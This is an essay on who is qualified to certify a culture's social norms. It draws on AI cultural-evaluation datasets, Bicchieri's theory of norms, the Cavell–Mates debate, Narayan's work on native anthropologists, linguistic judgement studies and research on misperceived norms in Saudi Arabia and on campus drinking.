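# Who Is Qualified to Certify What a Culture's Norms Are

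## What it means to certify a norm

Social norms are the informal rules of life in a group, such as who speaks first, how close to stand, and what a guest owes a host. They are not listed in statutes, so anyone who wants to know them has to learn them from people. Anthropologists live with a community and question its members, courts hear witnesses, and the makers of datasets for artificial intelligence (AI) pay people from a given place to write or check statements about it. Often they ask only a few people. To certify a norm is to record that a group has it, so that later users can treat the matter as settled. Those users normally see the record but never meet the people whose answers it is based on.

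The CulturalPersonas dataset is a small, well-documented example. In *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025) built it to test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, express personality in ways that fit six countries: Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. For each country, they gathered thirty highly cited academic articles and let GPT-4o draw on them. In their published prompt, they asked the model for ten sentences on the "core values/important aspects" of people living there. Those ten sentences became the country's norms. Two university students born and raised in the country then judged each norm, and the model wrote 3,000 test questions from the sixty norms.

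The paper describes the students' task in two ways. In the main text, they marked each norm as "culturally representative" or not, while in the appendix they answered the question "Is the norm relevant to the country?" These are different questions, because a rule that most people resent and half of them break is still relevant to a country, though it would be odd to call it representative.

In five of the six countries the two students agreed on every norm, and in Saudi Arabia they agreed on 90 per cent. Researchers usually correct such figures for chance, because two people who say yes to nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they know. The common correction is Cohen's kappa:

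κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own proportion of yeses but assigned them at random. When both say yes to all ten norms, p_o and p_e are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero. Dey and colleagues note that unanimity made kappa undefined in some countries, and report plain agreement instead. Kappa would be hardly more useful for the Saudi figure. If one student approved all ten norms and the other approved nine, p_o and p_e would both be 0.9 and kappa would be exactly 0, the value for agreement no better than chance.

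The agreement shows that two students per country found almost nothing to object to in a model's summary of academic writing about their country. The students may have been careful, but their agreement doesn't show it. Two careful judges would accept ten true statements, but so would two people who accept anything that sounds plausible, and Dey and colleagues report no false norms among the ten that could have told these cases apart. They nevertheless take the high scores as a sign that the model had extracted values which "closely relate to each culture". They acknowledge that treating a country as one culture simplifies it, and they warn against using their findings to stereotype individuals. Still, for each country they took two norms on which both students agreed and wrote them into an instruction telling a model to imagine being someone who grew up there and practises them.

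In anthropology, an informant is a member of a group who tells a researcher about the group's way of life. The students were local annotators, people whom a project recruits for being from a place, to write or label dataset items about that place. A label is the answer that the dataset stores as correct for an item. An informant can reply that it depends on the mother-in-law, and the ethnographer can write that down, but a yes-or-no label cannot record that condition.

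### Four readings of one sentence

Part of the difficulty is that the word "norm" covers two kinds of claim. The norms that Dey and colleagues print include a claim about what people do, that Indian families often live together in the same house, and a claim about what people approve of, that Japanese society highly values punctuality. A student could have good grounds for saying yes to one kind of claim and none for the other.

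The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has built a theory of norms on such distinctions. Her *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, separates a practice, which is what people do, from three kinds of belief. A personal attitude, which she calls a "personal normative belief", is what an individual thinks people ought to do, whatever others think. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others in the group do. A normative expectation is a belief about what others in the group think one ought to do.

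Suppose someone from an invented country reads the sentence "a guest should refuse the first offer of food" on a screen and has to press yes or no. The sentence can be read in four ways, and each needs its own question. The questions below are adapted from those that *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) proposed for studying child marriage.

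| Reading | The sentence is true if | A question that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | most guests refuse the first offer | The last time you ate at someone's house, did you accept at the first offer? |
| Personal attitude | most people think a guest ought to refuse | Some guests accept at the first offer. Is this good? |
| Empirical expectation | most people believe that most guests refuse | Out of 100 guests in your community, how many refuse the first offer? |
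| Normative expectation | most people believe that most others think a guest ought to refuse | Out of 100 people in your community, how many think a guest ought to refuse? |

Any one of these can hold while the other three fail. For example, people in the country might nearly always eat before they go out, and turn down the first plate because they are full. If each family thinks the habit is its own oddity, and nobody thinks that refusing is good manners or that anyone else thinks so, then only the practice exists. Alternatively, most people might privately think a guest ought to refuse, but accept because the food is good. If each person sees everyone accept and concludes that the others see nothing wrong with it, then only the attitude exists.

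An empirical expectation can also exist on its own. People may have learned from old films that guests in other households refuse, and see this as a quaint habit rather than an obligation, when in fact nearly everyone accepts. Bicchieri takes a fictional parallel from *The Sopranos*, whose characters follow what they wrongly believe to be Italian customs. A normative expectation can exist on its own too. There could be a country where guests accept, everybody knows it and nobody privately minds, yet each person believes that the others disapprove of accepting and do it only because they are weak-willed.

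Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most other members privately think. Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, explains how veiling could persist among women who mostly dislike it, because each takes the others' veils as a sign of religious conviction.

Invented cases show only that the readings can differ, but Bicchieri and colleagues report an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which they did. One player, the proposer, had $10 to divide with another, the responder, who could accept the proposal or reject it and leave both with nothing. The proposer could split the money evenly, keep $8 and give $2, or let a coin toss decide between those two divisions. All the responders thought the even split was fair, and the proposers guessed this correctly. But proposers estimated on average that 79 per cent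 of responders thought the coin toss was fair, when only 52 per cent did. Responders also misjudged what proposers would do, expecting 28 per cent to take the $8 when 12 per cent did. A proposer asked to certify that "people here think a coin toss is fair" would have overstated the size of a slim majority.

So the evidence has to match the reading. For the practice, someone must watch meals or ask people what they did last time. Watching meals does not reveal attitudes, so someone must ask people individually, in conditions where they will tell the truth. Where honest answers are risky, Bicchieri and colleagues favour having each respondent toss a coin in secret, say yes on tails regardless, and answer truthfully on heads. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes was dictated by the coin, but every no comes from the half who answer truthfully, so in a large sample doubling the share of noes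 gives roughly the true share.

Expectations are easier to collect, since almost anyone has some. But people guess lazily or project their own views on to their neighbours, so Bicchieri and colleagues suggest paying for accurate guesses. A guess counts as accurate if it matches what the neighbours said about themselves, and neighbours may distort their answers. In *Measuring Norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024) therefore advise researchers who use this kind of method on sensitive local norms to design their studies to keep that bias small.

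### When the four add up to a social norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri calls a rule R a social norm in a population P, for situations of type S, if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions. These people know that R exists and applies to S, and they prefer to follow it provided they believe (a) that enough of P follows it and (b) that enough of P expects them to follow it and may sanction them if they do not.

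The word "provided" matters most, because people follow a norm only if they have certain expectations of one another. If a guest would still refuse after learning that nobody else refuses and nobody would mind if she accepted, her refusal is a private habit or a moral conviction, however many others share it. Even perfect answers to all four questions in the table would not show whether behaviour depends on expectations, so Bicchieri and colleagues want experiments that change people's expectations and test whether their behaviour changes too.

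The definition has two consequences for anyone collecting norms. It requires only a sufficiently large part of the population, so a lifelong member of a culture can be unaware of one of its norms. And a norm can exist while hardly anyone visibly follows it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers described by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. They mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would later have to repay. An observer counting returned favours would have missed the norm of reciprocity, because the Ik were avoiding the obligations it would have created.

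The guest rule may not qualify as a social norm. *Diagnosing Norms* places rules of etiquette among descriptive norms, which people follow because they expect others to do the same, whether or not they believe others think they should. But Bicchieri also holds that the same practice can be a custom in one population and a social norm in another. If guests in the invented country refuse partly because they think their hosts would disapprove of an instant yes, the rule is a social norm there.

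Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), instead distinguish norms by accountability, meaning that norms put people in a position to praise and blame one another. A researcher who accepts this account would look first for reproach at the table. On either account, counting refusals would not settle whether there is a norm.

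### Four meanings of "qualified"

"Qualified", like "norm", has several meanings. It can mean that a person belongs to the group (membership), knows its norms (knowledge), resembles its members in the relevant respects (representativeness), or has a recognised right to speak for it (standing). Many people have more than one of these qualifications, which makes it easy to mistake one for another.

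First, a person can belong to a culture without knowing its norms. A woman whose parents emigrated before she was born holds the invented country's passport and considers herself one of its people. She takes food as soon as a host offers it and doesn't know that this surprises people. Her opinions on manners come from the place where she grew up, and nobody has asked her to speak for the country.

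Iran has a real counterpart to the guest rule in taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people decline what they mean to accept and insist on paying a driver who waves the fare away. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about people in her position. The study gave thirty short scenes to 33 people. Where a scene called for taarof, native speakers of Persian gave the expected response 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for heritage speakers, who typically learn a language at home in a family living abroad, and 42.3 per cent for non-Iranians. These gaps are rough because each group had only eleven people. The scores also measure agreement with an answer key that Gohari Sadr and colleagues drew from academic and cultural references and had native speakers review, so a native speaker's "error" may be a disagreement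 with the key.

The scenes also show how much there is to know. When a boss offers coffee, the employee should decline at first. When an employee brings a traditional drink from her own culture to a meeting, a chief executive who declines it may seem disrespectful. A person who had learned only "refuse the first offer" would get the second case wrong.

A person can know a culture's norms without belonging to it. A foreign cook who has worked in the invented country's houses for thirty years can tell when a refusal turns from polite to insulting. She is not one of its people, privately finds the custom silly, and would be astonished if anyone took her for its spokeswoman.

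Representativeness without the rest is a stranger case, though a possible one. Somewhere far away lives a man who happens to have the same table manners, and the same opinions about them, as the typical citizen of the country. A pollster could swap his answers for that citizen's and change nothing. But he has never heard of the place, and cannot tell anyone a thing about it. (Strictly, one person can only be typical; where people disagree, it takes a sample to represent them.)

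A person can have standing to speak for a country without knowing its norms firsthand or living by them. For example, governments sometimes appoint a foreign merchant as honorary consul in a distant port. He may speak for the country on official occasions even if he has never eaten in a home there and his own habits are nothing like those of its people.

Dey and colleagues chose student annotators for their membership in the culture, based on birth and upbringing. They report no separate test of what the students knew about their compatriots. They presumably assumed that people who grow up in a place learn its norms, which is plainly true of many norms.

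## Whether belonging to a group gives authority over its norms

Philosophers argued over a similar assumption in the late 1950s, about words rather than manners. Gilbert Ryle and J. L. Austin, both professors at Oxford, practised ordinary language philosophy, which tries to clear up philosophical problems by recalling how people use the words in them. Their work relies on remarks about what "we" say, which they made as native speakers of English, without surveying other speakers.

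At a philosophers' meeting at Stanford at Christmas 1957, Benson Mates, a logician at Berkeley, asked what entitled ordinary language philosophers to say how words are ordinarily used. His junior colleague Stanley Cavell defended them in *Must We Mean What We Say?*, and both published their papers in 1958. Nat Hansen reconstructs the exchange in *Must We Measure What We Mean?* and asks how well each argument has held up.

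### Two professors and one word

Ryle claimed that people ordinarily discuss whether an action was voluntary only when it seems to have been someone's fault. He wanted to show that philosophers create the problem of free will by stretching "voluntary" to cover every action. But Austin wrote that we may make a gift voluntarily, and people are rarely at fault for giving gifts. Mates asked what would happen in a larger sample if Oxford's professors of philosophy could not agree about usage.

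Mates treated remarks about ordinary use as descriptions that can be true or false. Since people often misreport their own speech, let alone other people's, he wanted evidence and proposed two ways of getting it. A researcher can observe many occasions on which someone applies a word and look for what they have in common. Or she can ask the person what the word means, then raise counterexamples and borderline cases until the answer stops changing. The two methods may give different results. Mates also warned that frequency alone would not prove Ryle right, because people may simply talk more about what they disapprove of. Similarly, if people remark on rudeness more than on courtesy, they may rarely mention a rule of manners that everyone keeps.

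Mates's example is weaker than it looks because, as Hansen points out, Ryle was discussing the adjective "voluntary" and Austin the adverb "voluntarily". Cavell replied differently, beginning by sorting statements about language into three types. An instance gives an example of what people say, such as "We say 'The gift was made voluntarily'". An explication spells out what people imply when they say it. A generalisation covers a whole class of cases, as Ryle's did with its "only when". Explications have to fit the instances, and generalisations have to fit both.

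Ryle had made a generalisation, and Austin's example of a voluntary gift was enough to refute it without a poll. Cavell expected Ryle to recognise the counterexample because Ryle spoke English too. But Cavell kept part of Ryle's idea, proposing that when we ask whether an action is voluntary, we imply that something about it is "fishy", though not necessarily wrong. Nobody asks whether an ordinary Christmas present was voluntary, but the question arises if a man gives the neighbourhood policeman $1,000 instead of the usual bottle.

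### Cavell's argument and its weak steps

His defence of native speakers can be set out in five steps:

1. A natural language is what its native speakers speak.
2. Evidence about what people say in the language therefore comes from native speakers.
3. So a native speaker who tells us "we say this" is supplying evidence, and normally needs none herself.
4. Someone who can tell us which words we use can equally tell us what we imply by using them.
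5. So a native speaker is normally entitled to give instances and explications without a survey.

The word "normally" allows for several exceptions. Cavell accepted that some questions require a survey of speakers, and that a speaker who feels unsure should ask another. He called frequent checking "a good policy, but not a methodological necessity". He also made an exception for subjects on which speakers need special information, such as the history of the language and how housewives understand political slogans. But for everyday matters, he thought a foreigner living in Munich who wanted a German expression could ask his landlady and would probably need no further research.

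Cavell claimed this authority for instances and explications, but he treated generalisations as claims to test. The norms that Dey and colleagues showed their students were generalisations, such as that Japanese society highly values punctuality. So even if Cavell's argument is sound, it gives little support to a student who approves such a statement on her own authority.

Constantine Sandis (2021), in *No Picnic*, defends Cavell by pointing out that the opening premise refers to native speakers in the plural. One speaker can be wrong about her language, and others can correct her, but no foreign ethnographer could show that all native speakers were mistaken, since there is nothing outside their practice for them to be mistaken about. This makes the community the source of evidence, but leaves open how far one member can speak for it. The philosopher Henry Jackman, whose objection Hansen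 reports, poses a dilemma. If a speaker knows for certain only the rules of her own speech, she can't assume that her neighbours follow them. If the language is shared, she may have got it wrong, like a competent speaker who consistently misapplies the word "arthritis". A lifetime of conversation gives her evidence for moving from "I say" to "we say", but only empirical evidence.

In 1963, Jerry Fodor and Jerrold Katz argued that being a source of evidence about a language does not entitle a native speaker to describe it, because speaking a language differs from talking about it. Her remarks about English can be false even though nearly everything she says in English is English. Hansen thinks they overstated this, because linguists routinely and successfully use speakers' judgements of whether a sentence sounds right. However, experiments find more variation in some judgements about meaning,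 so how far to trust a native speaker depends on what she has been asked.

The claim about implications is the weakest, and Cavell's own example counts against it. Working from sentences in a large collection of American English, Hansen asks whether the contraception in a family planning programme was going to be voluntary, and whether an administrative fee was. Both questions are about whether people could refuse, and neither suggests anything fishy. Fodor and Katz had already noticed that joining the army voluntarily doesn't fit Cavell's proposal either. So a native speaker thinking hard about one English word, in a paper defending native speakers, got the word's implications wrong. But as Sandis notes, Fodor and Katz also corrected him by reflecting on the language. They needed a good example and other speakers who would recognise it.

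Recognition can be unreliable when someone supplies an interpretation along with the example. Austin described an official who, hurrying to quell a riot, drives over a child's go-cart rather than stop to move it. Austin said that the official did this deliberately but not intentionally, and explained why. Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla gave readers the story in three versions: with Austin's explanation, with an explanation for the opposite verdict, and with none. Reversing the explanation easily reversed the readers' judgements, and readers who got no explanation showed no preference between the two words. A local annotator who receives a finished statement about her country may be influenced in the same way, especially if the statement is fluent and comes with a reason.

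Experimental philosophers, who use surveys and experiments on questions that others answer by reflection, have revived Mates's complaint. They would rather report that 79 per cent of subjects said something than write, as a traditional philosopher does, that one would surely say it. Sandis replies with Ryle's distinction between usage, what people do with a word, and use, the correct way to employ it. A poll could show that most people now say "beg the question" when they mean "raise the question", but not whether they are right to. Ryle compares an account of use to a cookery book, which has instructions for making an omelette but no information about what Parisian chefs do.

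This reply works best for settled rules. Sandis accepts that a misuse can become correct over time, and says no equation determines how many people must adopt it or for how long. A speaker who calls a new usage a mistake may therefore be defending a rule her community has dropped. She can't rule this out by consulting her own sense of the language, which may itself be out of date.

Hansen tries to defend Cavell by treating statements about what "we say" as proposals for how to use a word, which succeed if others adopt them. He compares them to "We send thank-you cards in this family". Someone with authority in the family can lay this down as a rule even if its members have usually sent no cards, so pointing to the missing cards would not refute her. The fitting challenge is "That's not for you to say". Sandis objects that Cavell expressly denied that the philosopher was instituting norms.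 He takes such statements to be true or false claims about existing rules, which fluent speakers usually know without gathering evidence, much as he knows his own name.

Neither reading would justify certifying a norm on one member's word. If she is proposing a rule, a dataset that stores her answer as a description misclassifies it. If she is reporting a rule she knows, other members must still be able to correct her.

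### From grammar to manners and morals

The argument does not carry over to manners, because it would need a premise like "a country's manners are how its people behave". That premise is false, since many people can break a rule of etiquette while still recognising it.

Sandis's distinction between two kinds of rules helps to explain the difference. Some rules define an activity, while others regulate an activity that exists without them. A player who moves her bishop along a row is no longer playing chess, or is playing a variant of it. People who ignore a "no picnic" sign are still having a picnic, and it may be a perfectly good one. Much of grammar is like the rules of chess, since a speaker who breaks enough of its rules ends up saying nothing. Most table manners are more like the picnic rule. In the invented country where guests should refuse the first offer of food, a woman who accepts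 it is still a guest at dinner, and her hosts understand that she has accepted.

This leaves room for dissent. The woman may know the rule and accept the food because she finds the custom silly. An observer who treated her behaviour as a sample of local manners, as a linguist treats speech as a sample of the language, would draw the wrong conclusion. He would have to ask her what the rule is, and her answer would be a description of other people.

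On Bicchieri's account, a social norm rests on people's expectations of one another. Each member can normally say what she herself thinks and expects without any research, so something like Cavell's argument holds for her own attitudes, but not for her neighbours'. If every speaker of a language took a word to mean "eye doctor" and used it accordingly, that is what it would mean. But with manners, members can share a mistaken belief about what the others think, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Asking more members what people in the group think would then only collect the same mistake again, though asking each what she herself thinks could expose it.

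Members of a group also share authority over manners less equally than authority over words. On Hansen's account, any English speaker may propose how "we" should use an English word. In the family with the thank-you cards, the grandmother and the six-year-old are both members, but she might set the rule, while he would be told that it was not for him to say.

On moral questions, dissent also affects how people use the word "we". Cavell's example is telling someone who is tempted to break a promise that "we keep our promises". The speaker is urging him to keep his, so a list of broken promises would not answer her. If annotators must say yes or no to "people here believe that a wife should obey her husband", two women who know equally well what their neighbours think can give conflicting labels. One says yes because her neighbours believe it, while the other says no because she is one of the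 people here and refuses to be counted among those who believe it.

The Munich landlady is still a good source for some questions. Her lodger needs to ask only her whether to take off his shoes at the door, because it is her home and, if the custom is general, she has probably seen many visitors follow it and a few break it. He would be unwise to rely on her alone for what Germans think about divorce.

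### Who counts as a native

It is harder to settle who belongs to a culture than who is a native speaker of English, which Cavell could take for granted for his purposes. Kirin Narayan's *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?* (1993) argues that no one is simply an insider. Anthropologists had long distinguished ordinary anthropologists, who study foreign societies, from "native" ones, who supposedly report on their own from within. For example, the British anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown wrote the foreword to M. N. Srinivas's study of the Coorgs, a people of southern India. He said that Srinivas, as an Indian, understood Indian ways of thought that a European could hardly grasp in many years.

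Srinivas was Indian, but when he did fieldwork in Rampura, a village in southern India, this did not give him the villagers' knowledge or their full confidence. He was a Brahman, a member of the priestly caste, who had grown up in a city and studied at Oxford, and the villagers seem to have found him entertainingly odd. The headman reprimanded him for shaving after a ritual bath instead of before it. Others treated him with affection but colluded in hiding the details of unpleasant incidents over sex, money and vendettas.

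How much of an insider Narayan seemed depended on the situation. She grew up in Bombay with an Indian father and an American mother of partly German descent. During her research in the Himalayan foothills, village women sometimes introduced her as a local, because her mother lived in the area, and sometimes as a visitor from Bombay. At weddings, where a foreign guest added prestige, she was introduced as the woman who had come all the way from America. She concludes that education, class, gender or length of acquaintance can at times matter more than the cultural identity associated with being an insider.

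She also describes knowing a norm without being able to explain it. As a child visiting her father's home town, she knew not to touch the Brahman cook while he served the food, but she could not have explained why in terms of purity and pollution. She learned those concepts later, as a scholar, along with much about village life that her urban childhood had not taught her. In Cavell's terms, she had the instance long before the explication. People who pass a test of correct behaviour may therefore still be poor at judging a written account of why they behave that way.

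Even if everyone is only partly an insider, a person raised in Bombay knows things about India that a newcomer does not. Narayan accepts this, and credits her own fieldwork to years of familiarity with the language and the people. She objects to treating the label "native" as proof of an authentic view that represents the whole group. People know a society, she writes, "from particular locations within it", and she would rather ask how each researcher is placed in relation to the people they study. Her evidence comes from anthropologists, who are unusually educated and mobile, but so are many of the people who label data in English for research projects.

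### Three rules for choosing annotators

AI researchers who want local judges need a rule for who counts as a member of the group. Three projects from 2026 used different rules, and Narayan's family is a useful test case for them.

The strictest rule for choosing judges comes from Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*. They prompted GPT-4o for chains of if-then statements about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, and recruited two people per country to judge samples of the output. Each judge had to be a native speaker of the local language, be proficient in English, have finished secondary school, have lived in the country for at least ten years, and have two parents who were natives living there. They also required "deep familiarity" with the culture, though they don't explain in their list of criteria how candidates demonstrated it.

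If India had been one of the countries, this rule would have excluded Narayan because of her mother. It would also have excluded her mother, who by 1993 had lived in India for over forty years. Taken literally, the rule excludes anyone whose parents have emigrated or died. But someone who left the country at ten could meet the residence condition for the rest of their life. The rule implies that parents pass culture on at home and the surrounding country reinforces it.

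A little evidence bears on the parental part of this theory. In Gohari Sadr and colleagues' study of taarof, heritage speakers of Persian gave the expected response less often than native speakers did, which suggests that family background can't fully replace life in the country. The study didn't cover people whom the parental rule excludes, such as an immigrant's child who grew up in Tehran, so it gives no reason to think they know less.

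The parental rule also fits badly with one of the questions that Tonga and colleagues asked. To count as culturally relevant, a statement had to be specific to the country, not universal or common to many cultures. Judging that requires knowledge of other countries as well as one's own. Narayan's mother, who knew both the United States and India, might have answered the question for India better than someone who had never left, but the rule would have excluded her.

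*JuICE* (2026) has a rule based on time. It is a collection of 7,470 cultural and linguistic errors in chatbots' answers, covering the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Its makers recruited 44 annotators who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned and were proficient in English and the target language. Suppose someone moves once, at age m, and her age now is a. If she moved into the country, she has lived there for a − m years and qualifies when

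a − m ≥ a/2, that is, when a ≥ 2m.

Under the residence rule, an immigrant who arrived at 30 becomes eligible at 60, while someone who left at 18 stays eligible until 36. Membership depends on accumulated exposure, so a person can gain or lose it. The rule would accept Narayan's mother for India but not for the United States, where, according to her daughter, her children had to teach her how to behave when she visited.

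However, the rule counts all years equally. A 30-year-old who left South Korea at 15 qualifies, though she may never have worked there, and work is one of the subjects the test questions cover. The language requirement excludes people who may have relevant knowledge. One error *JuICE* highlights is a story set in Bangladesh that puts its character in a coffee shop, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. A tea stall owner who speaks only Bengali could not have been an annotator. *JuICE* warns users against reading the annotated norms as an "absolute, monolithic truth" and recommends checking the annotators' demographic details, which is close to what Narayan asks of anthropologists.

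In *NORMVIZ*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) defined membership by origin. They built a test of whether AI systems can tell from an image if behaviour follows or violates a country's norms, and recruited 212 annotators in 16 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They screened for people from the country in question and, where they thought it applicable, of the corresponding ethnicity, such as "East Asian". An "East Asian" filter would exclude a woman born and raised in China by Nigerian parents, while the screening they describe sets no minimum period of residence. This treats culture as belonging to people by nationality and partly by ancestry. Yet anyone learning Japanese could learn one of the norms they give as an example, that a plate decorated with four fish makes a bad gift in Japan because the word for "four" sounds like the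 word for "death".

Yerukola and colleagues tested candidates as well as checking their origin. Candidates had to label five pairs of images whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance, and get both images right in at least four pairs. With three possible labels per image, someone guessing at random has a one in nine chance of getting a pair right and would pass about once in 1,440 attempts, so the test is a good way to screen out guessers. But the researchers chose unambiguous pairs, so passing is only weak evidence that someone can judge the cases on which people from their own country disagree.

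## How accurately people report their own community's norms

Researchers can test whether members of a group know its norms by asking some members what the others think, asking the others directly, and comparing the answers. Native speakers do well when linguists test them on grammar, but people are much worse at judging what their neighbours think about drinking or women's work.

### Native speakers on grammar

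Linguists who study syntax, the rules for building sentences, long worked without surveys, much as Cavell thought native speakers could. A linguist would invent a sentence, decide whether it sounded acceptable, and build a theory on that judgement. In *The need for quantitative methods in syntax and semantics research*, Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko (2010) objected that such a judgement is typically the linguist's alone and concerns a single sentence. The linguist may also be biased, and sentences read just before can affect how the next one sounds. In a shorter letter, Gibson and Fedorenko (2010) pointed to questionable judgements, including one from Gibson's own doctoral thesis, that had led to unsound theories.

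Other linguists then checked how often the informal method goes wrong. *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax* (Sprouse and Almeida, 2012) tested all 469 American English judgements from a popular textbook on 440 people who had no stake in the theories. Their responses agreed with at least 98 per cent of the judgements. *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample* (Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida, 2013) tested 148 contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, each a pair of sentences of which a linguist had judged one better. When participants had to choose between the two sentences, they significantly favoured the linguist's choice in 140 cases. Seven contrasts failed in all three of the study's tasks.

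Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), in *SNAP judgments*, tested another 100 contrasts from the same journal in two experiments, each with more than 200 speakers. They confirmed 89 in both experiments and 95 in at least one. But a contrast can be confirmed even when many speakers disagree with it. Speakers chose the linguist's preferred sentence more than 90 per cent of the time in only 52 contrasts, and in six they chose the other sentence more often. Linguists' judgments are therefore a good guide to which sentence most English speakers prefer, but a less reliable guide to the size of that majority.

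Mahowald and colleagues also worked out how few people a linguist could safely ask. Let p be the share of choices that would go to sentence A in a large experiment. From their own results they estimated how p varies among published contrasts, and found that knowing this is worth about as much as having already heard from six people who prefer A and one who prefers B. If n more people are asked and all choose A, the estimate of p becomes

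(5.9 + n) / (7 + n)

For five people this is 10.9/12, or about 0.91, and the linguist can be 95 per cent confident that p is at least 0.75.

Much of that confidence comes from the track record of published judgements. The formula gives 0.84 before anyone has answered (n = 0). Without the track record, a linguist would need twelve people who all agreed to reach the same lower limit. Mahowald and colleagues therefore recommend the method only when the researcher already believes that the contrast is clear. Certifying a norm because five annotators agreed would require a similar record of how often norms of that kind had held up.

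The evidence is also mostly about English. *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages* (Linzen and Oseki, 2018) points out that the debate had been limited to English, even though only about half of the judgements in *Linguistic Inquiry* were about English.

Participants in these experiments had an easy task in one respect, since they only had to report how a sentence sounded to them, not guess how it sounded to others. The linguists did generalise from their own reactions to other speakers, but that works well when nearly everyone reacts the same way.

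### What Saudi men thought other men thought

For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 at a hotel in Riyadh in October 2017, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew half of the others. They indicated anonymously on their phones whether they agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside the home". Then they guessed how many of the other 29 men agreed, and the closest guess won $20.

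"Misperceived Social Norms: Women Working Outside the Home in Saudi Arabia" describes a survey of 500 men in Riyadh. The men were asked whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and how many of the other men in their session would agree. Of the 500, 87 per cent agreed, but the average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low for their own session.

Bursztyn and colleagues describe this as pluralistic ignorance, which they define as most people holding an opinion while wrongly believing that most others hold the opposite one. The hotel result does not meet that definition. The median guess was 67 per cent, so the typical man knew that most of the others agreed and only underestimated how many. As an annotator, he would have correctly answered a yes-or-no question about the men in the room. But when the researchers telephoned three to five months later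 and asked about 30 random residents of the neighbourhood, men who had received no information guessed on average that only 44 per cent would agree. This time the men were not paid for accuracy, and they were guessing about different people. Still, an annotator's answer to "do most people here support this?" may depend on whom the annotator pictures as "people here".

The men might have claimed to support women working because it seemed the respectable answer. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 married Saudi men of the same ages across the country. Among those asked directly, 82 per cent said they supported it. Others took part in a list experiment, in which one random group counted how many statements on a list they agreed with, and another did the same for a list that also included the statement about women working. The difference between the two average counts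 gives the share who agree with the added statement, without any man having to reveal his own view. This method gave 80 per cent, so the wish to seem respectable explains little of the reported support. In this survey, 92 per cent of the men underestimated other men's support.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey at King Saud University in Riyadh, found that male and female students also underestimated support for women's right to work. However, three questions about how women's employment affects family life produced markedly different patterns. People who misjudge support for women's right to work may therefore not make the same mistake about whether others think mothers should work.

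### How people's own views affect their guesses

People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than people who reject it do. This false-consensus effect also appeared in the Riyadh sessions. Men who supported women working guessed on average that 18.7 of the other 29 agreed, while opponents guessed 13.4. The true figure was about 25, so both groups guessed too low, opponents by more.

The two errors can therefore occur together. Supporters' own views led them to guess higher than opponents did, but their guesses were still too low. They would have come closer to the truth by assuming that all 29 others agreed with them. A researcher who asks only one or two men will get an answer that depends partly on the men's own views, even if they are trying to describe the neighbourhood's.

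### What happened when researchers corrected the belief

Half of the men in the hotel, chosen at random, saw how the men in their session had answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. About 23 per cent of the uninformed men chose the service, compared with 32 per cent of the informed men. Among men who had not overestimated support, the shares were 21 and 34 per cent.

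In the follow-up calls, the informed men more often reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home since the experiment (16 per cent against 6) or had interviewed for one (6 per cent against 1). Their wives were only slightly more likely to be employed outside the home (9 per cent against 7), a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between telephone interviewing from home and better-paid interviewing in shopping malls. It told a random group of them that 82 per cent of young married men supported women's work, which raised the share choosing the malls by 15 percentage points, from 18 per cent.

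Bicchieri and colleagues call for experiments like these, and the results suggest that Saudi husbands' decisions depended partly on what they thought other men would approve of. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again afterwards, so some may have changed their minds about women working. But the effect was about the same size among men who had supported women working from the start.

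### Drinking on campus

Bursztyn and colleagues cite an older case of pluralistic ignorance, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 work on alcohol at American colleges. Students believed they were more uncomfortable with campus drinking than the average student, which cannot be true of students on average. They also overestimated how comfortable their friends were with it. Over a semester, male students' own attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, while women's did not. A mistaken belief about a norm can therefore become partly true, which is a reason to be careful about publishing claims about norms.

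Students misjudge what their peers do as well as what their peers think. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* describes research by H. Wesley Perkins and Michael Haines on more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges and universities. In most cases, actual drinking norms were far lower than most students thought. According to Haines, this is because students judge by the few drinkers who are most visible.

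People are not fully reliable even about their own behaviour. From the 1970s the anthropologist H. Russell Bernard, Peter Killworth and others compared people's accounts of whom they had talked to with records of their conversations. In a 1984 review of this and similar research, they concluded that about half of what informants report is probably wrong in some way. A researcher therefore can't establish what a community does just by adding up what its members say they did.

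### Why grammar is easier

English speakers hear many sentences a day, may get a puzzled look when they say an odd one, and have little reason to hide how a sentence sounds to them. By contrast, a Saudi man who thinks women should be allowed to work may not say so, for fear that other men will disapprove. His neighbours can still see whose wives go out to work, but only 4 per cent of the men in the national survey had a wife working outside the home. Neighbours who judged by what they saw would therefore greatly underestimate support for women working.

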